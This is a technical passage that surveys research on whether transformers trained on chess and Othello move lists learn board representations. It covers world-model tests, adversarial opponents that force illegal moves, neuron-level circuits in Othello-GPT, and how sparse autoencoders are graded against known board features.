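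Human games also contain information that random games lack, such as how strong the players are. Karvonen averaged the larger network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. Adding this "skill vector" to the activations in normal games against Stockfish raised the win rate slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%, and subtracting it cut the win rate to 11.9%. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%.

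A plausible explanation is that the network predicts what the players in the game record would do next. After 20 random moves the players look weak, so it predicts weak moves, and the skill vector counteracts this. The network's moves therefore depend on how a position arose as well as on the position itself. This matters for the next test, which requires a network to treat different move sequences the same way if they lead to the same board.

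### Two routes to one board

Vafa and colleagues began their 2024 work on Othello with a weakness in the usual test, which checks whether a network's next move is legal. They imagined a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the grid is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven encodes nothing about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Two positions may also allow the same next moves and differ in which moves are legal only much later, so a test has to compare longer continuations.

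Let $L_W(s)$ be the set of legal continuations after a list of moves $s$, and let $L_m(s)$ be the set that the model accepts. In practice, Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each of its moves a probability above 1%. A model has recovered the rules if $L_m(s) = L_W(s)$ for every legal $s$. This implies a property that they can test by sampling. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ lead to the same board, then

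$$L_m(s_1) = L_m(s_2).$$

They sampled 30 continuations from the model after $s_1$ and checked whether it also accepted them after $s_2$. A single rejected continuation counted as a failure. For pairs of different boards, they measured recall and precision. Recall was the share of continuations legal on only one board that the model also accepted only on that board. Precision was the share of continuations the model accepted on only one board that were in fact legal only on that board.

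A further test used detours. While the model played out a game, they sometimes replaced its move with another legal one, either chosen at random or the one it ranked lowest. They then counted the games that the model finished without an illegal move. The results for Li's two models, in per cent, were these:

| Test | Championship | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same continuations | 0 | 98 |
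| Different boards, precision | 65 | 99 |
| Different boards, recall | 27 | 100 |
| Legal games, no detours | 100 | 100 |
| Legal games, 1% random detours | 66 | 99 |
| Legal games, 10% random detours | 5 | 97 |
| Legal games, 50% random detours | 1 | 99 |
| Legal games, 10% lowest-ranked detours | 1 | 99 |
| Legal games, 50% lowest-ranked detours | 0 | 97 |

The synthetic model passes almost everything and the championship model fails badly, though the championship model's score of 0 on the same-board test is somewhat harsh. A model of expert play gives many legal moves a probability near or below 1% because they are bad moves, and different openings may suggest different players, as in Karvonen's chess network. Small differences in these probabilities are enough to fail a pair of move lists that lead to the same board. Davis and colleagues found that such lists produced much more similar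 activations in their chess network than unrelated lists did, especially in the deeper layers, but similar activations do not guarantee identical sets of accepted moves.

The detour results do not have this problem, because they count only illegal moves. With detours on 1% of moves, about 55% of 60-move games contain none, so a score of 66% means the model made an illegal move in most of the games with a detour. Without detours, the championship model finished every game legally, although about 5% of its top predictions on unseen human games were illegal. Its own moves apparently keep it in positions like those in its training data.

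### Enough of the board to move

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether training on Othello makes a network quicker to learn other things about the board. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network a little further on a small set of labelled move lists. Then they checked its answers for new lists, and repeated the procedure with other random labels. A network that organises games by board should give the same answer to lists that lead to the same board.

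A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this test, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The same architecture without Othello training scored 0.71. The trained transformer scored 0.62 for giving different answers for different boards, while the untrained one scored 0.84. In four other architectures, Othello training raised the first score but lowered the second.

Vafa and colleagues then trained networks to output the board itself. The boards often contained errors but frequently had the same legal moves as the correct board, because many discs don't affect which moves are legal next. A transformer receives the whole move list again at every step, so its training hardly penalises it for misplacing a disc that doesn't matter yet.

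This result seems to conflict with the probes that read over 99% of squares from Li's synthetic model. But the 2025 network's top prediction was legal only about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for Li's model. The methods also measure different things. Further training on a new task works through the network's output, so it may not make good use of a board that a probe can find in a middle layer.

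### An opponent that looks for illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity tested chess networks with a stricter standard. Let $W(s)$ be the set of legal moves after a legal sequence $s$, and let $m(s)$ be the move that the network chooses. The network is sound if

$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every legal } s \text{ with } W(s) \neq \emptyset.$$

A network is sound if it never makes an illegal move, even if it ignores many legal ones. A single illegal move disproves soundness, so even Li's synthetic model is unsound, because it occasionally predicts one. Testing how easily an opponent can force an error is more informative than testing whether a network is perfectly sound.

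Balogh and Jelasity's opponent plays White and makes only legal moves. Before each move, it checks the network's response to every option and picks the one after which an illegal reply gets the highest probability. The attack succeeds if the network then makes an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over. They ran it from 1,000 ten-move openings taken from each network's training data.

They tested 24 networks, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training methods. The first method was ordinary next-token prediction, and the second trained the network to spread its probability evenly over all legal options. The other two repeated these methods but also trained a linear probe together with the network to output the board. On ordinary test games, the networks with the largest training sets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time.

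None of the 24 was sound. The table gives the percentage of games in which an attack variant that maximises the total probability of illegal replies succeeded. For comparison, the first column of figures is for an opponent that plays random legal moves against the next-token network.

| Training games | Random opponent, next token | Attack, next token | Attack, next token + board | Attack, all legal moves | Attack, all legal moves + board |
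|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 million random | 85.4 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| 10 million random | 67.3 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 96.7 | 91.1 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 82.3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 8 million by chess engines | 14.9 | 64.4 | 66.1 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| 16 million human (Lichess) | 10.7 | 48.1 | 41.7 | 95.1 | 94.7 |

The next-token network trained on Lichess games looks the most reliable, but much of that reliability comes from familiar openings. The original attack succeeded against it in about 39% of games. When Balogh and Jelasity started games with random legal moves, the success rate rose to 67% after 20 such moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. Like the championship Othello model, the network does best when the game stays close to human play.

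Training on random games worked well in Othello but did not solve the problem in chess. The difference may be partly due to the tests used. Against the next-token network trained on 10 million random games, the original attack succeeded 97% of the time, while an opponent that always played the network's lowest-ranked legal move, as in Vafa's detours, succeeded 52% of the time. The synthetic Othello model's good detour scores therefore do not show that it would withstand a stronger opponent.

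Some of the failures are only weak evidence about whether the networks learned how pieces move. In about half of the original attack's successes against that same network, the network wrongly declared that the game was over. Many networks trained on all legal moves broke down suddenly after move 150, the maximum length of the training games. But Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with 24 networks of another architecture, LLaMA. These networks made most of their errors before move 150, and the original attack succeeded against them in 65% to 100% of games.

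### Does the network use the decoded board?

Balogh and Jelasity also concluded that, in most of the networks, the board decoded by the probe has no causal role in the move predictions. One of their opponents chose legal moves to make the decoded board as wrong as possible. This misled the probes but was much less effective than the main attack at causing illegal moves. They also calculated which changes to the final activations would improve the move prediction and which would improve the decoded board. The two directions of change were almost perpendicular.

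This appears to contradict the successful edits by Karvonen and by Davis and colleagues, but the experiments differ in several ways:

| | Karvonen | Davis and colleagues | Balogh and Jelasity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Probes best at 6 of 8 and 12 of 16 | Probes best around 7 and 8 of 12 | Last layer only |
| Labels | Mine/yours, separate probes for each side's turns | White/black | White/black |
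| Test | Delete a piece from the activations | Delete a piece from the activations | Mislead the probe with legal moves, compare gradients |

The labels are unlikely to explain the disagreement. Davis and colleagues also used white and black labels, and their edits worked. In Karvonen's experiment, "mine" always meant white for one set of probes and black for the other, so each set in effect had fixed colours.

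The choice of layer matters much more. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, edited the board representation at different depths of an eight-layer Othello network. Edits at a single depth worked best after layers 4 and 5 and failed from layer 6 onward. They attribute this to the network assembling the board in its middle layers and then using it to compute the legal moves. Hazineh and colleagues' edits to the last two layers of their network also failed, which is consistent with this.

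Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer of their networks, after which the only remaining step is the conversion into token scores. That step computes weighted sums, which cannot in general check combinations of conditions, such as whether every square between a rook and its destination is empty. If a network uses its board representation, it must therefore do most of these checks in earlier layers. The representation still present in the last layer would then have little influence on the output, even if the network had used it a few layers before.

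The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Balogh and Jelasity show that the board in the last layer has little effect on the next move, but they did not edit the middle layers, so their experiments cannot rule out that the networks use a board there. High probe accuracy does not show that a network uses a board, either. Brodjian and colleagues trained a network on a version of Othello in which discs never change colour and any given square always receives the same colour of disc. Probes read this board perfectly, but no edit changed the predicted moves, since the network did not have to represent colour separately from the square.

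The attacks do show that accurate board information is not enough for legal play. Training the Lichess network to also output the board raised its probe's accuracy to almost 100%, but the attack in the table still succeeded in 41.7% of games. When the opponent that misleads the probe forced the ordinary Lichess network into an illegal move, that move was also illegal on the decoded board in about 81% of cases. Across all the networks, attempts to move a piece that had no legal move were among the most common errors. A network can make this error because its board is wrong or because it applies the rules incorrectly to the right board.

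## How the network works out the board, and tools graded against it (2023–2026)

Probes and edits show that Li's synthetic Othello model represents the board and uses that representation, but not how it computes the board from a list of moves or the legal moves from the board. Since 2023, several researchers have traced parts of this computation through individual attention heads and neurons. They number the model's eight layers from 0 to 7.

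### Empty squares and flipped discs

Empty squares are the easiest part, because apart from the four in the centre, a square is empty exactly when its token has not yet appeared. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg traced this information to the attention heads of layer 0, which copy earlier moves to the current position. If $E(m)$ is the vector with which move $m$ enters the network, and $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the matrices through which head $h$ reads and writes, the head adds a multiple of

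$$E(m)\,V_h\,O_h$$

to the stream. For the best-matching head, the cosine similarity between this vector and the probe's "empty" direction for the same square averaged −0.862, so the head in effect writes "not empty". A probe for empty squares was right 76.8% of the time before these heads and 98.9% immediately after them. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a note on the same circuit, adds that the latest move needs no head, because its own vector already marks the square.

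Disc colours are harder to work out. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained a linear probe to tell which discs the latest move had flipped. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged discs that had been flipped) and recall (the share of flipped discs that the probe flagged), was 0.97 out of 1. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for a captured disc made the network predict moves as if the capture had not happened. Its predictions averaged 0.49 errors with this edit, compared with 1.69 without it.

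An ordinary program would start from the opening position and flip the discs each move captures, one move after another. Othello-GPT cannot do this for a whole game, because it has eight layers and a game has up to 60 moves.

The network sometimes finds the legal moves before it has worked out the whole board. At each layer, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg checked whether the probe had all 64 squares right and whether the residual stream, converted directly into move scores, already ranked the legal moves first. From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. By then few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a simpler check may be enough. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in late positions, which suggests that it uses both the board and a simpler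 check.

### Many local rules

In summer 2024, a team in a research training programme under Nanda tried to reverse-engineer the rest. Their best guess was that the network has no compact algorithm for updating the board and relies on a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board and are usually but not always right. They could not rule out that a compact algorithm exists alongside the rules.

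Their clearest example, worked out in *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, concerns the squares B4, C4 and D4, which lie in a line below A4:

1. When a player moves to A4, the move's own vector and a neuron in layer 0 signal that A4 is the latest move.
2. This signal activates neuron 421 in layer 1, which pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".
3. If nobody has played B4 yet, neuron 377 in layer 0 suppresses neuron 421. If B4 appears earlier in the move list, three attention heads pass this on and switch neuron 377 off.

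Neuron 421 also stays inactive when C4 is empty, though the note does not trace how. The rule makes sense for a capture down the column. A player who has just captured B4 and C4 by playing A4 must own D4, and all these discs are "yours" for the player who moves next. But a move to A4 can instead capture along the row or a diagonal and leave the column unchanged.

In 13 of 50 games, B4 or C4 did not become "yours" when a player moved to A4. In six of these games, one of the two squares was empty, and neuron 421 correctly stayed inactive. In the other seven, at least one of the squares held a "mine" disc, and the neuron pushed the representation in the wrong direction, but later layers corrected this, usually by layer 3 or 4. Even in the position that led to the discovery, the rule accounted for only 20–25% of the change in how the network represented C4.

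The team found more regular behaviour in the step from the board to the legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs along a line that make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. The team treated each neuron as an on/off detector and compared it with groups of patterns that make the same move legal. Using only neurons in layers 4 to 6 that respond to a single move, they matched 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 above 0.99. With all neurons and a threshold of 0.9, they matched 90.6%.

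Switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, which suggests that several neurons support each move. In layer 7, switching one off raised the probability by 15%. The team suspected that this last layer lowers the probabilities of legal moves to make them more even, since the network had trained on games in which every legal move was equally likely.

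"Heuristic" describes the first half of the computation better than the second. In the first half, the A4 rule is a guess that later layers sometimes correct. In the second half, the 1,036 patterns are Othello's legality rule written out square by square, so a neuron that matches some of them almost perfectly is applying the rule itself.

The network's method may be suited to its architecture rather than inferior. To work out which discs a move flips, the network needs the previous board, which depends on earlier flips. The finished version of that board exists only in the later layers, which leaves almost no layers in which to update it. The network therefore has to work from partly finished boards, and one way to do so is to use rules that are probably right. It must also check every square in a single pass, so even a short program that loops over the squares would look like a mass of separate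 local checks if built into such a network.

Using many parallel rules may therefore be close to the best that eight layers can do. If a short description could generate all the rules, there would be little difference between a bag of rules and an algorithm. The A4 neuron does not apply its rule in other columns, but other neurons might, so the A4 case does not show whether such a description exists.

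### How much the rules explain

Finding such neurons by hand is slow. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from at most four yes/no questions about the contents of squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when these well-described neurons were replaced with their trees, layer by layer, but removing the neurons caused a sharp drop in accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6.

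They then tested whether a neuron serves the particular pattern that its tree describes. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons that matched the first. If the trees are right, the move should lose probability when only the first pattern is on the board and keep most of it when only the second is. For the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 area, the results were these:

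| Effect of switching the neurons off | First pattern present | Second pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Cases in which it fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Cases in which it fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The effect is specific to the pattern, but its size ranges from twofold for the average to tenfold for the strictest threshold. In about two-thirds of cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability without the neurons that supposedly mark it as legal. Singh and colleagues conclude that there are other mechanisms they have not found.

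One such mechanism may lie in the attention heads. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, notes that most heads attend either to the current player's moves or to the opponent's, in proportions that hardly vary from game to game, and give less weight to distant moves. Maar proposes that they copy each disc's colour from earlier positions, with extra weight on those where it flipped, so the result is roughly the colour the disc had after its last flip. For 81.8% of occupied squares, a version of the heads' input reduced to a few probe directions reproduced the colour that the real attention layers wrote. Unlike the A4 rule, this is a general mechanism for tracking the board.

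Maar expected the neurons to do the rest of the disc flipping, each handling a particular line and end square. To test this, Maar kept only the neurons that matched the captures in a given move and replaced all others with their average activation. In the early layers, the network flipped discs no more accurately than when every neuron was replaced this way. It did better only in later layers, where Maar had kept many neurons.

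Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, but warns that the test covered only one set of rules and that the code may contain a bug. The A4 case suggests another explanation. If a typical rule supplies only a quarter of a change, removing everything outside the list of matched neurons could break the computation even if the rules are real. The evidence for rule-like neurons is strong for legal moves and much weaker for updating colours.

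### Grading sparse autoencoders

The methods above start from a human list of what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find the list itself. It is a small network that takes an activation vector $x$ and learns, without labels, to approximate it as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where the $d_i$ are directions from a large learned set and $b$ is a constant vector. The coefficients $f_i(x)$ are never negative, and most of them are zero for any given input. In the standard version, training minimises the approximation error plus a penalty $\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$, which keeps the number of active features small. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to one concept.

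Nobody has a complete list of the concepts a language model uses, so nobody can count how many an SAE has missed. Researchers usually rely on indirect measures, such as the average number of active features, or how well the network still predicts when the SAE's approximation replaces the real activations. An SAE can do well on both and still have features that make no sense to people.

In Othello, the board features are known. In an early test in 2024, researchers trained their own Othello network and an SAE with 1,024 features. They scored each feature by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Linear probes exceeded 0.9 for 180 of the 192 combinations of square and content, all except the 12 for the centre squares. SAE features exceeded 0.9 for only nine, and all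 nine detected empty squares.

Part of the failure came from the set-up. Training on an earlier layer and changing the SAE's design raised the count to 33. The network was also weak, and 5% of its top predictions were illegal, although another group reported very similar results with Li's much better model. Single squares may also have been the wrong thing to count. The penalty pushes an SAE to use few features at once, so if a row of three friendly discs is common, one feature for the whole row incurs a smaller penalty than three for its squares.

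Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, designed two scores that separate these possibilities. They define a board property as a function $g$ that gives 1 or 0 for any board, such as "there is a knight on f3". They turn each SAE feature into a detector $\phi_{i,t}$ that is on when the feature exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum. The first score, coverage, asks whether each property in a set $G$ has a feature of its own:

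$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\,\max_{t,\,i}\,F_1(\phi_{i,t};\,g).$$

The second, board reconstruction, lets features work together. On 1,000 games, they label each feature with every property that holds at least 95% of the time when the feature is on. On 1,000 new games, they predict a property whenever any feature with that label is on. This gives a predicted board $P_t(x)$, which they compare with the true board $b_x$:

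$$\mathrm{Rec} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\,\max_t\,F_1(P_t(x);\,b_x).$$

Here $D$ is the set of test positions. A feature for a row of three discs earns little coverage but helps to reconstruct three squares. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, on Li's Othello model and a chess model trained on human games. The best scores for the contents of squares were these:

| Score | SAE, random weights | SAE, trained network | Linear probe |
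|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Together, the features therefore encode most of the board, even though many squares have no clean feature of their own. The low scores on random networks show that the SAEs pick up something the trained network learned.

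The published Othello coverage score of 0.52 needs a correction. Cao and colleagues point out that the scoring code leaves out the 64 properties for empty squares but still divides by all 192, so an SAE can score at most 128/192, or 0.667. If the 0.52 comes from the same code, it is 78% of the maximum. The linear probe's 0.99 is above that limit, so it must have been calculated differently, and the gap between the SAE and the probe is smaller than it looks.

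The comparison with probes is also uneven, because a probe trains on the same labels that the score uses. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) prefers SAEs for Othello-GPT, arguing that they separate combined features more robustly, while probes mainly detect what is useful for classification. Both assessments can be right, because a probe is better at reading a property that someone has already named, while an SAE can find one that nobody listed. In the chess model, Karvonen and colleagues found a feature for moves that answer a check by creating a pin. The score counts such a feature only if the researchers have listed that property.

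They also compared types of SAE. The standard penalty makes active features weaker than they should be. A Gated SAE avoids this by deciding separately which features are active and how strong they are. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues proposed a cheaper remedy, *p*-annealing, which replaces the penalty by

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)^p$$

and lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training. As $p$ approaches 0, the sum approaches a simple count of the active features. Standard SAEs with *p*-annealing consistently beat those without it and reached about the same coverage as Gated SAEs, which need 50% more computation each time they run. The new scores also favoured SAEs with 8,192 features over those with 4,096, a difference that the older indirect measures missed.

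### Do the grades carry over to language models?

A good grade on a board-game model is useful mainly if it predicts how well a tool will work on models where the answers are unknown. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a new design on both kinds of model. The design addresses a problem called absorption. A large SAE may have a feature for female names and another for "Lily", and because training favors using few active features, the general one stops responding to "Lily". A Matryoshka SAE keeps its early features general by requiring the first few thousand to approximate the activations by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on.

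On Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, with about 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, while a comparable SAE without nesting had a rate of 0.49. The Matryoshka SAE's approximation was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%. On the chess model, Matryoshka did not differ significantly from four other types in coverage or reconstruction, except that it did somewhat worse with more than 150 active features. A researcher choosing an SAE by its chess score would therefore have had no reason to pick Matryoshka, despite its much lower absorption rate on Gemma.

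Bussmann and colleagues suggest that size explains part of this. The chess model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so 150 active features take up a large share of them. The choice of properties probably matters too. "Knight on f3" has no obvious subtypes that could absorb it, the way "Lily" can absorb part of "female name". A score based on the contents of squares therefore hardly tests for the problem that Matryoshka SAEs solve. The absorption test on Gemma also used known answers, the first letters of words, so language offers ground truth too, but only for small, isolated properties.

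The team that proposed the local-rules hypothesis also worried that Othello-GPT is too large for the game. Its 25 million parameters seemed far more than it needs, since a network of the same size can learn chess, whose tree of possible games is almost $10^{100}$ times larger. With so much spare capacity, the network can memorise separate rules for each part of the board. A language model, by contrast, has to fit many more features into its activations than they have dimensions, and SAEs are designed largely to separate the features that overlap as a result. The team proposed training networks of different sizes on Othello to see whether smaller ones develop overlapping features or more compact algorithms. Hazineh and colleagues had already trained smaller networks, but they studied the board representation rather than this question.

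### Detecting illegal moves without labels

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that coverage and reconstruction, which measure what an SAE contains, do not show whether its features are useful. Cao and colleagues gave SAEs a practical task, helping to detect illegal moves from Othello-GPT's activations. Any single move is rarely illegal, but when the network generated 1,000 games by sampling from its probabilities, 115 contained at least one illegal move.

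Their detector does not learn from examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation vector $z_t$ travels from one move to the next,

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert,$$

and compares this with the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for legal games at the same point:

$$g_t = -\frac{d_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

A step that is shorter than usual gives a high $g_t$. The final score for a move is proportional to the average of $g$ over that move and the next three, minus the average of $g$ over the four moves before. The method therefore needs games known to be legal, and it can score a move only after three more have been played.

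To test the detector, Cao and colleagues took 500 games, replaced one move in each with an illegal one, and compared the illegal move's score with that of a legal replacement at the same point. The AUROC was about 0.68, meaning that a randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about two-thirds of the time. The detector was better at catching moves that capture nothing (0.76) than moves to occupied squares (0.60). A linear probe trained on labelled examples reached 0.94, so the detector leaves much of the available information about legality unused.

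They then measured the steps in the features of eight types of SAE, chosen to have similar numbers of active features. Several improved on the raw activations, and a Gated SAE did best, with an AUROC of about 0.75. That figure is probably slightly too high, because they picked the best of the eight using the same 500 games they scored it on. On the raw activations, the threshold that best balances the two kinds of error catches about two-thirds of illegal moves but also flags more than a third of the legal replacements.
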